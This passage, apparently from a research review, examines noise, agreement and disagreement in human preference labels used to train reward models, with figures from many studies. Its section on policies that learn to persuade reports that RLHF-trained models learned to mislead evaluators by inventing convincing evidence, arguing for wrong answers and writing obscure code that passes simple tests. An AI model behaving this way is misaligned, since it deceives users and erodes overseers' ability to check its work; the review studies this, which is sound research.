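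Agreement was also a poor guide to progress over the ten rounds of the main experiment. Fleiss' kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, probably because one clip in each pair increasingly showed a clearly better attempt. Yet by the end of the last round, policies trained on the crowd's labels had fallen behind those trained on error-free labels, with average scores of 0.61 against 0.96 for standing and 0.80 against 0.91 for walking. In the first round, the crowd's labels matched the error-free labels on only 58% to 75% of pairs but produced better policies on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the crowd's option to call two clips equal, whereas the error-free labels always marked one clip as better, even when both showed aimless flailing.

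These are small experiments on movement, and teaching a figure to walk from 100 labels is very different from training a chatbot. But in both these experiments and the summarisation study, the lowest-agreement pairs made the worst training data, and choosing the highest-agreement pairs brought no reliable gain over choosing at random.

### Single labels and unanimous labels

A project with one label per comparison can't sort its comparisons by annotator agreement, and it has to decide whether more labels are worth paying for. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CharacterFlywheel* at Meta, which trains AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators independently judged which of two replies was more engaging. The researchers then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs on which all three agreed, every pair with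 all three labels, and every pair with one of its labels picked at random. They trained one kind of reward model that scores each reply separately and another that reads both replies together, and tested each on single labels and on unanimous pairs.

| Training data | Separate scores, single-label test | Separate scores, unanimous test | Joint reading, single-label test | Joint reading, unanimous test |
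|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these pairs | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

On the unanimous test, all three versions of the data gave about the same improvement, four to six points. Most of that improvement disappeared on the single-label test because errors in the test labels shrink the measured gain. If test labels are right with probability $p$, the measured gain is the gain in true accuracy multiplied by $2p-1$, as the previous section showed. With labels that are right 65% of the time, a gain of 4 points appears as 1.2, and detecting it takes about eleven times as many test comparisons. A project that tests its reward models on single crowd labels could therefore improve its training data considerably and see almost no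 gain. The unanimous test contains only clear cases, so it can't show whether a model handles close ones.

The single labels did as well as the unanimous ones, which is also roughly what the formulas predict. If three annotators, each right 80% of the time, label 10,000 pairs, they all agree on about 5,200. Of those labels, 98.5% are right, so the unanimous set is worth about 4,900 clean labels. One random label for each of the 10,000 pairs is worth 3,600. Extra labels have quickly diminishing returns, so this difference would be hard to see in a reward model's accuracy. But the unanimous set took 30,000 judgements to produce, and 30,000 single labels on different pairs would have been worth 10,800 clean ones. Nie and colleagues add that engagement is subjective, and that tasks requiring factual precision may still need stricter agreement.

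In its 2020 summarisation project, OpenAI found that leaving out low-confidence labels did not improve its reward models, and neither did leaving out the labels of weaker workers. If every label has the same weight in training, the value of $n$ labels is $n$ times the square of the average of $2p-1$, where $p$ is the probability that a label is right. Removing a small group of workers raises that value only if their $2p-1$ is less than half that of everyone else. If the others are right 84% of the time, removing the weak workers helps only if they are right less than 67% of the time. OpenAI had already let its worst labellers go, so those who remained were probably above that level. Where a project has not done this, removing people who guess should help.

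Deleting comparisons can also leave gaps in what the reward model learns. Nie and colleagues kept adding batches of comparisons as their product changed. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 matched 72.5% of the choices in the September batch but only 57.2% of those in the October batch. After they added the October batch to the training data, the next model matched 71.5% of the September choices and 72.1% of the October choices. The annotators' guidelines had hardly changed, so the drop probably came from new kinds of conversations and replies. A filter that removes most comparisons of one kind could leave a similar gap, which more accurate labels on the remaining comparisons would not close.

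### Errors added on purpose

Sorting real labels changes both the labels and the kinds of pairs in the training set. Researchers can isolate the effect of the labels by keeping the pairs fixed and corrupting their labels.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the labels in HelpSteer2, which run from −3 to 3, with random ones. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 comparisons in which one response counts as better. The reward model did as well with a quarter of the labels replaced as with the original labels, and it still learned something useful with half replaced. Random labels often favour the right response by chance, so replacing a quarter of the labels reverses only about 11% of them. By the formulas, this still cuts the value of the dataset by about 44%, but the reward model's score did not fall.

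They also moved labels by a single step, for example from "better" to "slightly better". Even when they moved every label, average scores stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, against 84.3% with the original labels. Their training method estimates from the data how large a difference in score each step of the scale represents, so it can adjust for annotators who are consistently too harsh or too mild. This suggests that teaching annotators to use the strength scale in exactly the same way matters less than making sure they pick the right response.

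Sun and colleagues varied the share of wrong preference labels from 5% to 38%. They treated an existing reward model's preferences as correct and simulated annotators of different skill levels who reproduced them imperfectly, with most mistakes on close pairs. They trained new reward models on 40,000 of these labels, used each one to pick the best of 500 responses to new prompts, and scored the picks with the existing model. All the new models did worse as errors increased, but the size of the drop depended on the training method. The usual Bradley–Terry loss was best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. With more errors, a simpler method that ignores the pairing and trains a classifier to tell winning responses from losing ones did better. Most published agreement rates imply more than 10% errors, so many projects would be in the range where the simpler method was ahead. However, the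 labels were simulated, and the new models were small networks that took a fixed numerical summary of each response as input.

Sun and colleagues also varied which responses the simulated annotators compared. They generated ten responses to each prompt and paired either the best with the worst or the two in the middle. Reward models trained on the best-and-worst pairs worked well, but those trained on the middle pairs often failed to pick better responses than the language model already gave. Random pairs, which most projects use, were about as close in quality as the middle pairs. These results seem to contradict the experiments in which high-agreement pairs had no advantage. One possible reason for the difference is that the best-and-worst pairing kept every prompt in the training set, whereas selecting by agreement also discards prompts that tend to produce similar responses.

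Errors also seem to average out when real people make them. As noted earlier, Anthropic's largest preference model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than did the crowd workers whose labels had trained it. In a related test for InstructGPT, OpenAI divided its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of held-out labellers. The small drop means that the models had mostly learned preferences the labellers shared. But all five groups had passed the same screening and worked under the same instructions, so the test could not reveal a habit common to the whole team.

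### Losses designed for noisy labels

If errors are unavoidable, a project can also change the loss so that they do less harm. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, propose losses $\ell$ for which $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is always the same constant $K$, where $z$ is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. If random errors reverse a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, the expected loss on a pair becomes

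$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K$$

As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the errors shrink the loss by a fixed factor and add a constant, so the same scores still minimize it. The method therefore does not need an estimate of $\varepsilon$, unlike the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues.

The Bradley–Terry loss lacks this property. If the reward model scores one response 3 points higher and the label favours the other, the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.95, close to its maximum, so an accidental click on an obvious pair has a large effect on the scores. With the symmetric loss $\ell(z) = \sigma(-z)$, the slope is about 0.05 whichever response the label favours.

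Nishimori and colleagues show that one-sided errors are equivalent to uniform ones, because swapping the order of two responses reverses the label. Suppose the better response comes first in 80% of pairs, and annotators never err on those but get half of the others wrong. This affects training in the same way as a uniform error rate of 10%. The proof assumes that errors don't otherwise depend on the pair, but real annotators make more mistakes on close pairs. A symmetric loss also discards information about how strong a preference is, pushing the scores as far apart when 51% of people prefer a response as when 99% do. The researchers argue that this is acceptable because a policy can improve whenever the reward model gets the order right. They tested the loss on a synthetic dataset of handwritten digits and in training language models, and report that policies improved despite noisy labels.

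Another approach is to leave suspicious labels out during training. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that compares each label with the reward model's current predictions for responses with similar meaning, then ignores a fixed share of the labels, those that fit worst. The researchers tested it on three public datasets, flipping labels in the training data but not in the test data. On HelpSteer, the reward model explained 9% of the variation in the test labels with ordinary training and 31% with the new method. The figures were 64% and 77% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and 40% and 46% on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4.

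The effect on the policies was smaller. Pan and colleagues trained two language models with the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models and had another model judge the safety of their answers on three tests. For one language model, the scores rose from 0.727 to 0.745, from 0.217 to 0.268 and from 0.658 to 0.684. For the other, which was already safer, the gains were between 0.012 and 0.036. The comparison did not include policies trained on the unflipped labels, so it is unclear how much of the damage from the flipped labels the method repaired. The method also works best when the share of ignored labels is close to the true error rate, which a project would have to estimate. It can't find mistakes that annotators make consistently on similar responses, because those labels agree with each other.

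Results from larger reward models are a reason for caution about changing the loss. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports average scores on seven benchmarks for one family of 27-billion-parameter reward models, and every version with a modified loss scored below the original.

### Estimated error rates in public datasets

Pan and colleagues also used a program called Cleanlab to flag labels in five public datasets that are probably wrong.

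| Dataset | Source of labels | Items checked | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Trained annotators | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | Crowd workers | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Users of an online forum | 355,456 | 47.8% |

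The program judges single responses, so it suits the three datasets with ratings of individual responses better than the last two, which contain comparisons. A response can win a comparison because the alternative was worse, and it then looks like a bad response with a good label although nobody made a mistake. The table is therefore not a reliable ranking of annotators, even though the trained ones are near the top and the crowd is near the bottom.

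The 39% of labels flagged as errors in Anthropic's data is also hard to reconcile with the roughly 63% agreement Anthropic measured between its workers and researchers. Workers who were wrong 39% of the time would agree with an infallible researcher on 61% of comparisons, and with fallible researchers less often. The flagged share could therefore be the true error rate only if the researchers were almost never wrong, but OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of summaries. The 3.6% error rate for HelpSteer is probably too low, because a program that looks for labels that differ from those of similar items will find few errors when annotators share the same habits.

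### Comparisons between whole datasets

The largest differences between reward models appear when researchers change the entire dataset. Wang and colleagues report results on Chat-Hard, the part of RewardBench where a reward model has to prefer a great response over a good one. Reward models built on Llama-3-70B scored no higher than 60% when trained on Anthropic's crowd data, Open Assistant, which volunteers labelled, or the first HelpSteer dataset. The same language model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. Chance is 50%, so the models had learned very little about such pairs from the three older datasets.

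The annotators for the first HelpSteer dataset were also trained, but the model that learned from their ratings did no better than 60%. HelpSteer2's advantage must therefore have come from something other than an introductory course, such as its repeated ratings, clearer guidelines and heavy filtering.

The older datasets also differed in what people had to label. Wang and colleagues point out that Anthropic's data and Open Assistant used simple prompts and responses from a few models that were weak by later standards. Annotators who compared only poor responses could not have taught a reward model to separate good responses from great ones, however careful they were. The test is also flawed because GPT-4 decided the right answer for some Chat-Hard prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. That would not have helped HelpSteer2, whose labels come from people, but it makes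 the exact percentages less meaningful.

Label format matters much less than the choice of dataset. Wang and colleagues had annotators both rate and compare the same pairs of responses, then trained reward models on each format. On Chat-Hard, a model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 84.2%, and models trained on comparisons scored 78.5% to 83.5%, depending on how the loss used the strength of preference. Combining the two formats gave at most 85.7%.

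The third NVIDIA dataset has about four times as many comparisons as the second and adds specialist annotators, but training on it did not always produce better reward models. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset, with six different losses. Averaged over the 18 combinations, the models scored 77.9% on RewardBench after training on the second dataset and 73.8% after training on the third. On RM-Bench, a harder collection, both averages were about 61.5%. However, a 70-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained on the third dataset scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, about ten points above the best earlier reward models. A larger model may be needed to benefit from specialists' judgements on code and science, or the two groups' training methods may have differed in ways that affected the scores more than the labels did.

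*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a very large dataset that builds on careful human labelling. People first verified a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. They had to check facts with a search engine and could consult language models, but remained responsible for the final decision. Language models then labelled many more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. After each of eight rounds, the researchers looked for pairs that resembled those the current reward model got wrong and had the language models label these next. Unlike filtering by agreement, this method seeks out difficult cases and spends more effort on them.

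The final selection contained 26 million pairs. A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on them averaged 79.3% on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8%. The researchers credit both the amount of data and its quality, and their tests of individual parts of the procedure suggest that the human checks and the protocol helped. Language models produced most of the training labels, so the result doesn't show that human labels alone would have been enough.

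Such large gains seem to conflict with the experiments in which filtering and random errors hardly mattered. A rough calculation shows that random errors can't account for the difference. At 63% agreement between workers and researchers, 3.8 labels are worth one clean label, so the roughly 160,000 pairs in Anthropic's dataset are worth about 42,000 clean ones. Even if the researchers were never wrong, which would make the workers' error rate 37%, the dataset would still be worth about 11,000. HelpSteer2 began with roughly 10,000 pairs in total. If random errors were the only problem, Anthropic's dataset should have produced a reward model at least as good. The rest of the gap has to come from the prompts, the quality of the responses, or mistakes and tastes that the workers shared, which extra labels would not average out.

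## Shared mistakes and real differences of opinion

Extra labels make up for random errors but not for a shared mistake, where most annotators prefer the worse response for the same reason. They also cannot settle a real difference of opinion, where careful annotators prefer different responses and nobody is wrong. An agreement rate alone does not show which of these a project has.

Suppose any two annotators agree on 68% of comparisons. They may all be trying to choose the better response and accidentally choosing the other one 20% of the time. They may be trying to choose the longer response, because they believe longer is better, and making accidental choices just as often. Or every choice may be deliberate, with 80% of people preferring one response in each pair and 20% preferring the other.

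| What lies behind the 68% | An annotator repeats their own choice | A vote among many annotators picks |
|---|---|---|
| Random error only | 68% | The better response |
| A shared mistake plus random error | 68% | The longer response |
| Divided opinion | 100% | The response most people like |

Asking annotators to repeat some choices would reveal divided opinion. Shared mistakes don't show up in the labels, so finding them takes an outside check, such as a reference book or a program's tests. Training can teach annotators to be careful and show them what they overlook, but where opinion is divided, it can only teach them which side to take.

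### Broken links and confident answers

Anthropic's workers often preferred replies with broken web links, although Bai and colleagues had told them in written instructions that "lying isn't helpful". Practice with feedback would probably remove this mistake, because workers can test a link by clicking it, without any expertise.

The largest preference model trained on these workers' labels had a related weakness. It picked the better response in 86% of a set of test comparisons, against an average human score of 75%, but it was confidently wrong on three. In all three, the better response admitted ignorance and the worse one sounded informed. For a question about US presidential elections, the better response apologises for not knowing and suggests a web search. The worse one cites a government website and says that there are 270 electors (there are 538) and that a candidate needs at least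 250 (the correct figure is 270). Anthropic's researchers had written these test responses, so the model may have failed because the responses were unlike its training data, but annotators who reward a knowledgeable tone would produce the same result.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of tone by giving language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowd workers from Prolific then marked errors in the responses, and the researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. The table gives the share of responses that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

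| Hidden instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the authoritative responses the most accurate, while the researchers found them the least accurate. Careless mistakes by the workers would have reduced the difference between the rows but not reversed it. The researchers' percentages match 6 errors in 48 cautious responses and 14 in 57 authoritative ones, too few to be sure that the authoritative responses really contained more errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing, which could have biased their judgments. Still, the workers missed about nine in ten of the errors that the researchers found in authoritative responses, compared with fewer than half of those in cautious ones.

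Lack of time probably explains much of this. The instructions told workers to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for a pair of responses, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour. That leaves less than three minutes to check two texts for seven kinds of error. Combining the workers' judgements may have caused more errors to be missed. In the first part of the study, four workers judged each response and the most common answer counted. If each worker has a 25% chance of noticing an error, and a tie counts as half, the combined answer catches only about 16% of errors. Voting helps when most annotators are right, but here it would overrule a single worker who had looked something up.

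Preference labels depend on the same judgements. Other workers' ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the response seemed. In the first part of the study, a factual error lowered the overall rating far less than a refusal did. Workers who had filled in a checklist of errors before giving an overall rating gave more weight to nearly every error on the list. A checklist is a cheap form of instruction that evidently changes what people reward, but it can't help much if a confident tone has already misled them about the facts. Hosking and colleagues suggest that a selected pool of trained and well-motivated annotators could partly solve the problem, but they did not test this.

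### Policies that learn to persuade

A small shared mistake in the labels can grow during policy training, because the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after this training. In one task, 35 evaluators hired on Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. All the evaluators practised on warm-up examples, and the researchers checked their accuracy.

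The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of arguments for answers, and the other from users' votes on ChatbotArena, a website where people compare chatbots. The programming model earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests of each program, which imitated how evaluators had checked programs in a pilot.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after | All judgements that were wrong, before and after |
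|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, ChatbotArena votes | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

After the models were trained, evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors when judging the trained models' outputs, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. Laziness does not explain it either, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

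The programmers also shared a mistake. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with whether the program worked. If their errors had been independent, the second correlation would have been the square root of 0.63, or about 0.79.

In the pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and tended to look for familiar faults, such as code that reads past the end of a list. After training, the model made fewer of these faults. Its programs were tangled and hard to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their tests, which the wrong programs often passed. The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

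A course that taught every annotator the same quick checks would therefore raise agreement but could make this problem worse, since the policy would have only one set of checks to get past. Practice on the current policy's outputs, with answers that somebody has verified slowly, seems more promising, though it would need repeating whenever the policy changes. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different skill or give anyone more time, so the benefit of either is unknown. More time alone may not be enough, because the people whose judgements of arguments trained the first reward model had no time limit, and the resulting policy still misled later evaluators. A policy trained instead on whether its answers were correct misled people much less often.

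### Mistakes that come from the instructions

Training can also create a shared mistake. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined the instructions for 14 datasets of questions that crowd workers wrote to test language models. On average, 73% of the examples in each set of instructions followed a single pattern of words, and about 60% of the workers' questions followed the same pattern. In one dataset about how long events last, every example asked "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions, although there are many other ways to ask this. In another, 4 of 11 examples asked for the name of a person or thing, but almost 60% of the workers' questions did.

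For these two datasets, the researchers also compared questions that workers had written without seeing any examples. The pattern was much less common in those questions, which suggests that it did not come mainly from the task itself. The pattern also affected what models learned. Smaller models trained only on questions with the pattern scored 56 on average on test questions that followed it and 42 on those that did not.

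These workers were writing questions, and nobody has shown that examples affect preference labels to the same degree. But if the better response is also the longer one in most practice comparisons, annotators may learn to prefer length. They will then agree with one another, and with any researcher whose test items have the same flaw. Parmar and colleagues found that more examples did not necessarily help, so they recommend varied ones, such as a different random sample for each worker from a growing pool. A project that shows all its annotators the same practice set is more exposed to this problem than one that lets workers interpret the task for themselves, as Anthropic did.

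### Divided opinions in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues treated a pair of responses as a real disagreement if annotators preferred different ones and at least one annotator found the difference clear. If three annotators find A slightly better and one finds B slightly better, the pair does not count, but it does if any of the four finds their choice clearly better. In HelpSteer2, a gap of one point between an annotator's two ratings counted as a slight preference and a larger gap as a clear one. Counting pairs this way gave the shares mentioned earlier, 39% for MultiPref and 24% for HelpSteer2.

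The researchers then read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with a kappa of just under 0.6. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
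| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

An unclear request can have two good answers. When one user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described the database in the first person and the other imitated its command prompt. Annotators who chose differently had understood the request differently. Only the last row covers something annotators could have got wrong, and even there they may have noticed the same error but disagreed about how much it mattered.

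The evidence that most disagreement comes from individual taste is indirect, because Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so a hurried choice can easily be mistaken for a preference about length. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study often disagreed about a pair in one format but not in the other, which suggests momentary judgements more than settled tastes. Repeating some of the comparisons with the same annotators would show how much of the disagreement is stable.

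The effect on reward models is clearer. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, once with the majority label for each pair and once with every annotator's label. The table shows the average probability the models gave to the response they scored higher, on held-out pairs.

| Kind of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
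|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Divided | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Divided, with clear preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

On MultiPref, the reward models were as confident about divided pairs as about agreed ones, and on HelpSteer2 they were only slightly less confident about divided pairs. Training on all the labels lowered the models' confidence overall, but not noticeably more on the divided pairs. In theory, Bradley–Terry should turn a vote of seven to three into a modest difference in scores, but each pair had only a few labels, and the models had to predict opinions about responses they had never seen. They seem to have learned which features usually win without learning which ones divide people.

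A single score also cannot show disagreement, because a response that everybody finds acceptable can have the same average as one that half of people love and half dislike. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model that predicts both an average and a spread for each response. They tested how well it could separate pairs that people disagreed about from pairs they agreed on, using a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ordinary Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and two much larger public reward models also scored below 0.5 on MultiPref. The new model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted people's choices as accurately as the ordinary models. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that projects can keep information about disagreement, which a majority vote discards, without losing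 accuracy.

A policy trained on an ordinary reward model would learn to satisfy one group of users, for example by always giving long answers with headings. Training annotators would not prevent this. If a project taught them that short answers are better, they would agree more about length and fewer pairs would look divided, but some users would still prefer long answers.

### Labels that may not be preferences

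Zhang and colleagues treat most disagreement as genuine differences in taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether many labels express a preference at all. They draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently months later. They divide annotators' responses into four types. Non-attitudes are answers from people with no view. Constructed preferences are views formed on the spot from whatever stands out. Measurement artifacts come from faults in the task, such as a confusing question. Genuine preferences are fairly stable over time and across different wordings.

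In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, the researchers found 44 cases where someone had rated an identical reply more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person rated a routine reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are. Among all near-identical pairs in PRISM, about 80% had ratings less than 15 points apart.

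PluriHarms is a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts are. When two prompts meant the same thing but were worded differently, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it. Consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than inconsistent ones. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

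Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes labels towards leniency, since removing purely random error should have left the averages about where they were. But the filter may have removed people partly for being moderate. Someone who rates every dangerous prompt close to 100 can hardly contradict themselves by 15 points, while someone with moderate ratings has room to vary in both directions. If the filter did this, the 18.6% measures how much the verdicts depend on who is in the group, and the labels after filtering are not necessarily better. The researchers say that nobody knows yet whether such filtering improves a reward model. The study also used ratings of single items, which probably vary more than choices between two responses.

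Ghafouri and colleagues consider two objections that matter for training. The first is that inconsistent annotators may be inattentive, in which case better instructions and dismissals would solve the problem. The researchers reply that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that neither demographic nor psychological traits predict it, so a project can't easily screen for it. The second objection is that an unstable choice can still be informative. An annotator who picks A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, which is what the Bradley–Terry model describes. The researchers accept this for constructed preferences, but not where the annotator has no view or where the choice follows the wording or order of the options.

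An annotator can also be consistent without having understood the question as intended. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will repeat their choices reliably, and so will someone who always reads it as "emotionally supportive", but the two will disagree even if their tastes are the same. Training suits this problem well because the project can specify which meaning it wants. Training would also make labels based on non-attitudes more consistent, since people with no opinion will readily follow a rule, but those labels would reflect the opinion of whoever wrote the rule.

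### Whose view annotators should learn

Whether this is a fault depends on what the labels are for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways of instructing annotators. Prescriptive instructions discourage personal judgement, so that a model trained on the labels applies one belief consistently. Descriptive instructions encourage it, so that researchers can survey and model different beliefs. They recommend that every project explicitly choose one, because many datasets are partly subjective by accident and serve neither purpose well.

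The prescriptive approach resembles what Coyne calls extension, in which annotators stand in for the developers. His other two models give annotators an independent role. In the evidence model, they tell the developers something new about the world or about what a community believes. In the authority model, they decide on behalf of the public, and the developers follow the decision even if they disagree. Coyne classes OpenAI's projects from 2019 to 2022 as extension. InstructGPT's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants by how well the applicants agreed with them. Anthropic's 2022 project, whose researchers hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd", comes closest to the evidence model.

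Supporters of training annotators to the researchers' view argue that a company answers for what its model says, and if its own staff made the choices, everyone knows whom to blame. A company also has a reasonable claim to decide its product's tone. The approach is practical too, because agreement with the researchers then measures exactly what the project wants and any disagreement counts as error. Critics reply that this leaves value judgements to a few people whom nobody chose. It also copies the researchers' blind spots into every label. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a policy's answers are as easily persuaded as anyone else.

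The opposing case is that annotators contribute something researchers lack, such as knowledge of a subject or membership of the public that will use the model, and that correcting their answers would destroy this contribution. Good replies are that workers may all miss the same errors, as Hosking and colleagues found, and that few pools of annotators represent any wider group. Coyne argues that annotators gain authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developers have agreed in advance to accept their decisions. One objection is that people whom the developers hire and instruct can never have authority over them. Coyne answers that governments set up independent agencies that then constrain those governments. In his view, a company that claims this independence for its annotators while dismissing them for disagreeing with it would be shifting responsibility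 onto people who never had the power to decide.

Coyne's solution is to match the model to the kind of question. The table gives his examples, and its last column applies his advice about checking annotators to training them.

| Kind of question | Coyne's example | Whose judgement counts | Training that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | The developers' | Correct annotators until they match the researchers |
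| Fact | Is the advice about a medicine's dose correct? | People with relevant knowledge | Teach them to check, and correct them against reliable sources |
| Offensiveness | May the model repeat offensive words from popular music? | The community's | Explain the task but leave the answers alone |
| Political controversy | Should the model name the winner of the 2020 US election or refuse? | A representative panel's | Explain the task but leave the answers alone |

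Some of these assignments are debatable. Coyne assigns the question about the 2020 election to the public because the dispute is over whether the model should answer at all, but the election had a winner, so a reader could reasonably treat the question as factual. He also assumes that developers know no more than annotators about factual matters. That may be true of medicine, but the researchers in Hosking and colleagues' study found far more factual errors than the crowd workers did, perhaps because the researchers took longer.

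Under this scheme, the role of training varies across the causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues listed. Disagreements about length and format are mostly matters of style, which a developer may settle with a rule. Errors in a response are matters of fact, and training can help annotators judge them more accurately. Correcting annotators is hardest to justify when they disagree about safety and refusals, as was common in MultiPref, because these disagreements often depend on what a community finds acceptable or who has the right to decide.

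A single question about overall preference mixes all of these together. Coyne notes that OpenAI asked its labellers to make sure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without telling them whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the public's. He suspects that such instructions partly explain the low agreement in many projects, and recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities. The Peking University group's results give him some support, since its workers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference. With separate labels, the developer must decide how much each quality should count in the final reward. Coyne does not say how to set those weights, but he points out that any single reward already contains them.
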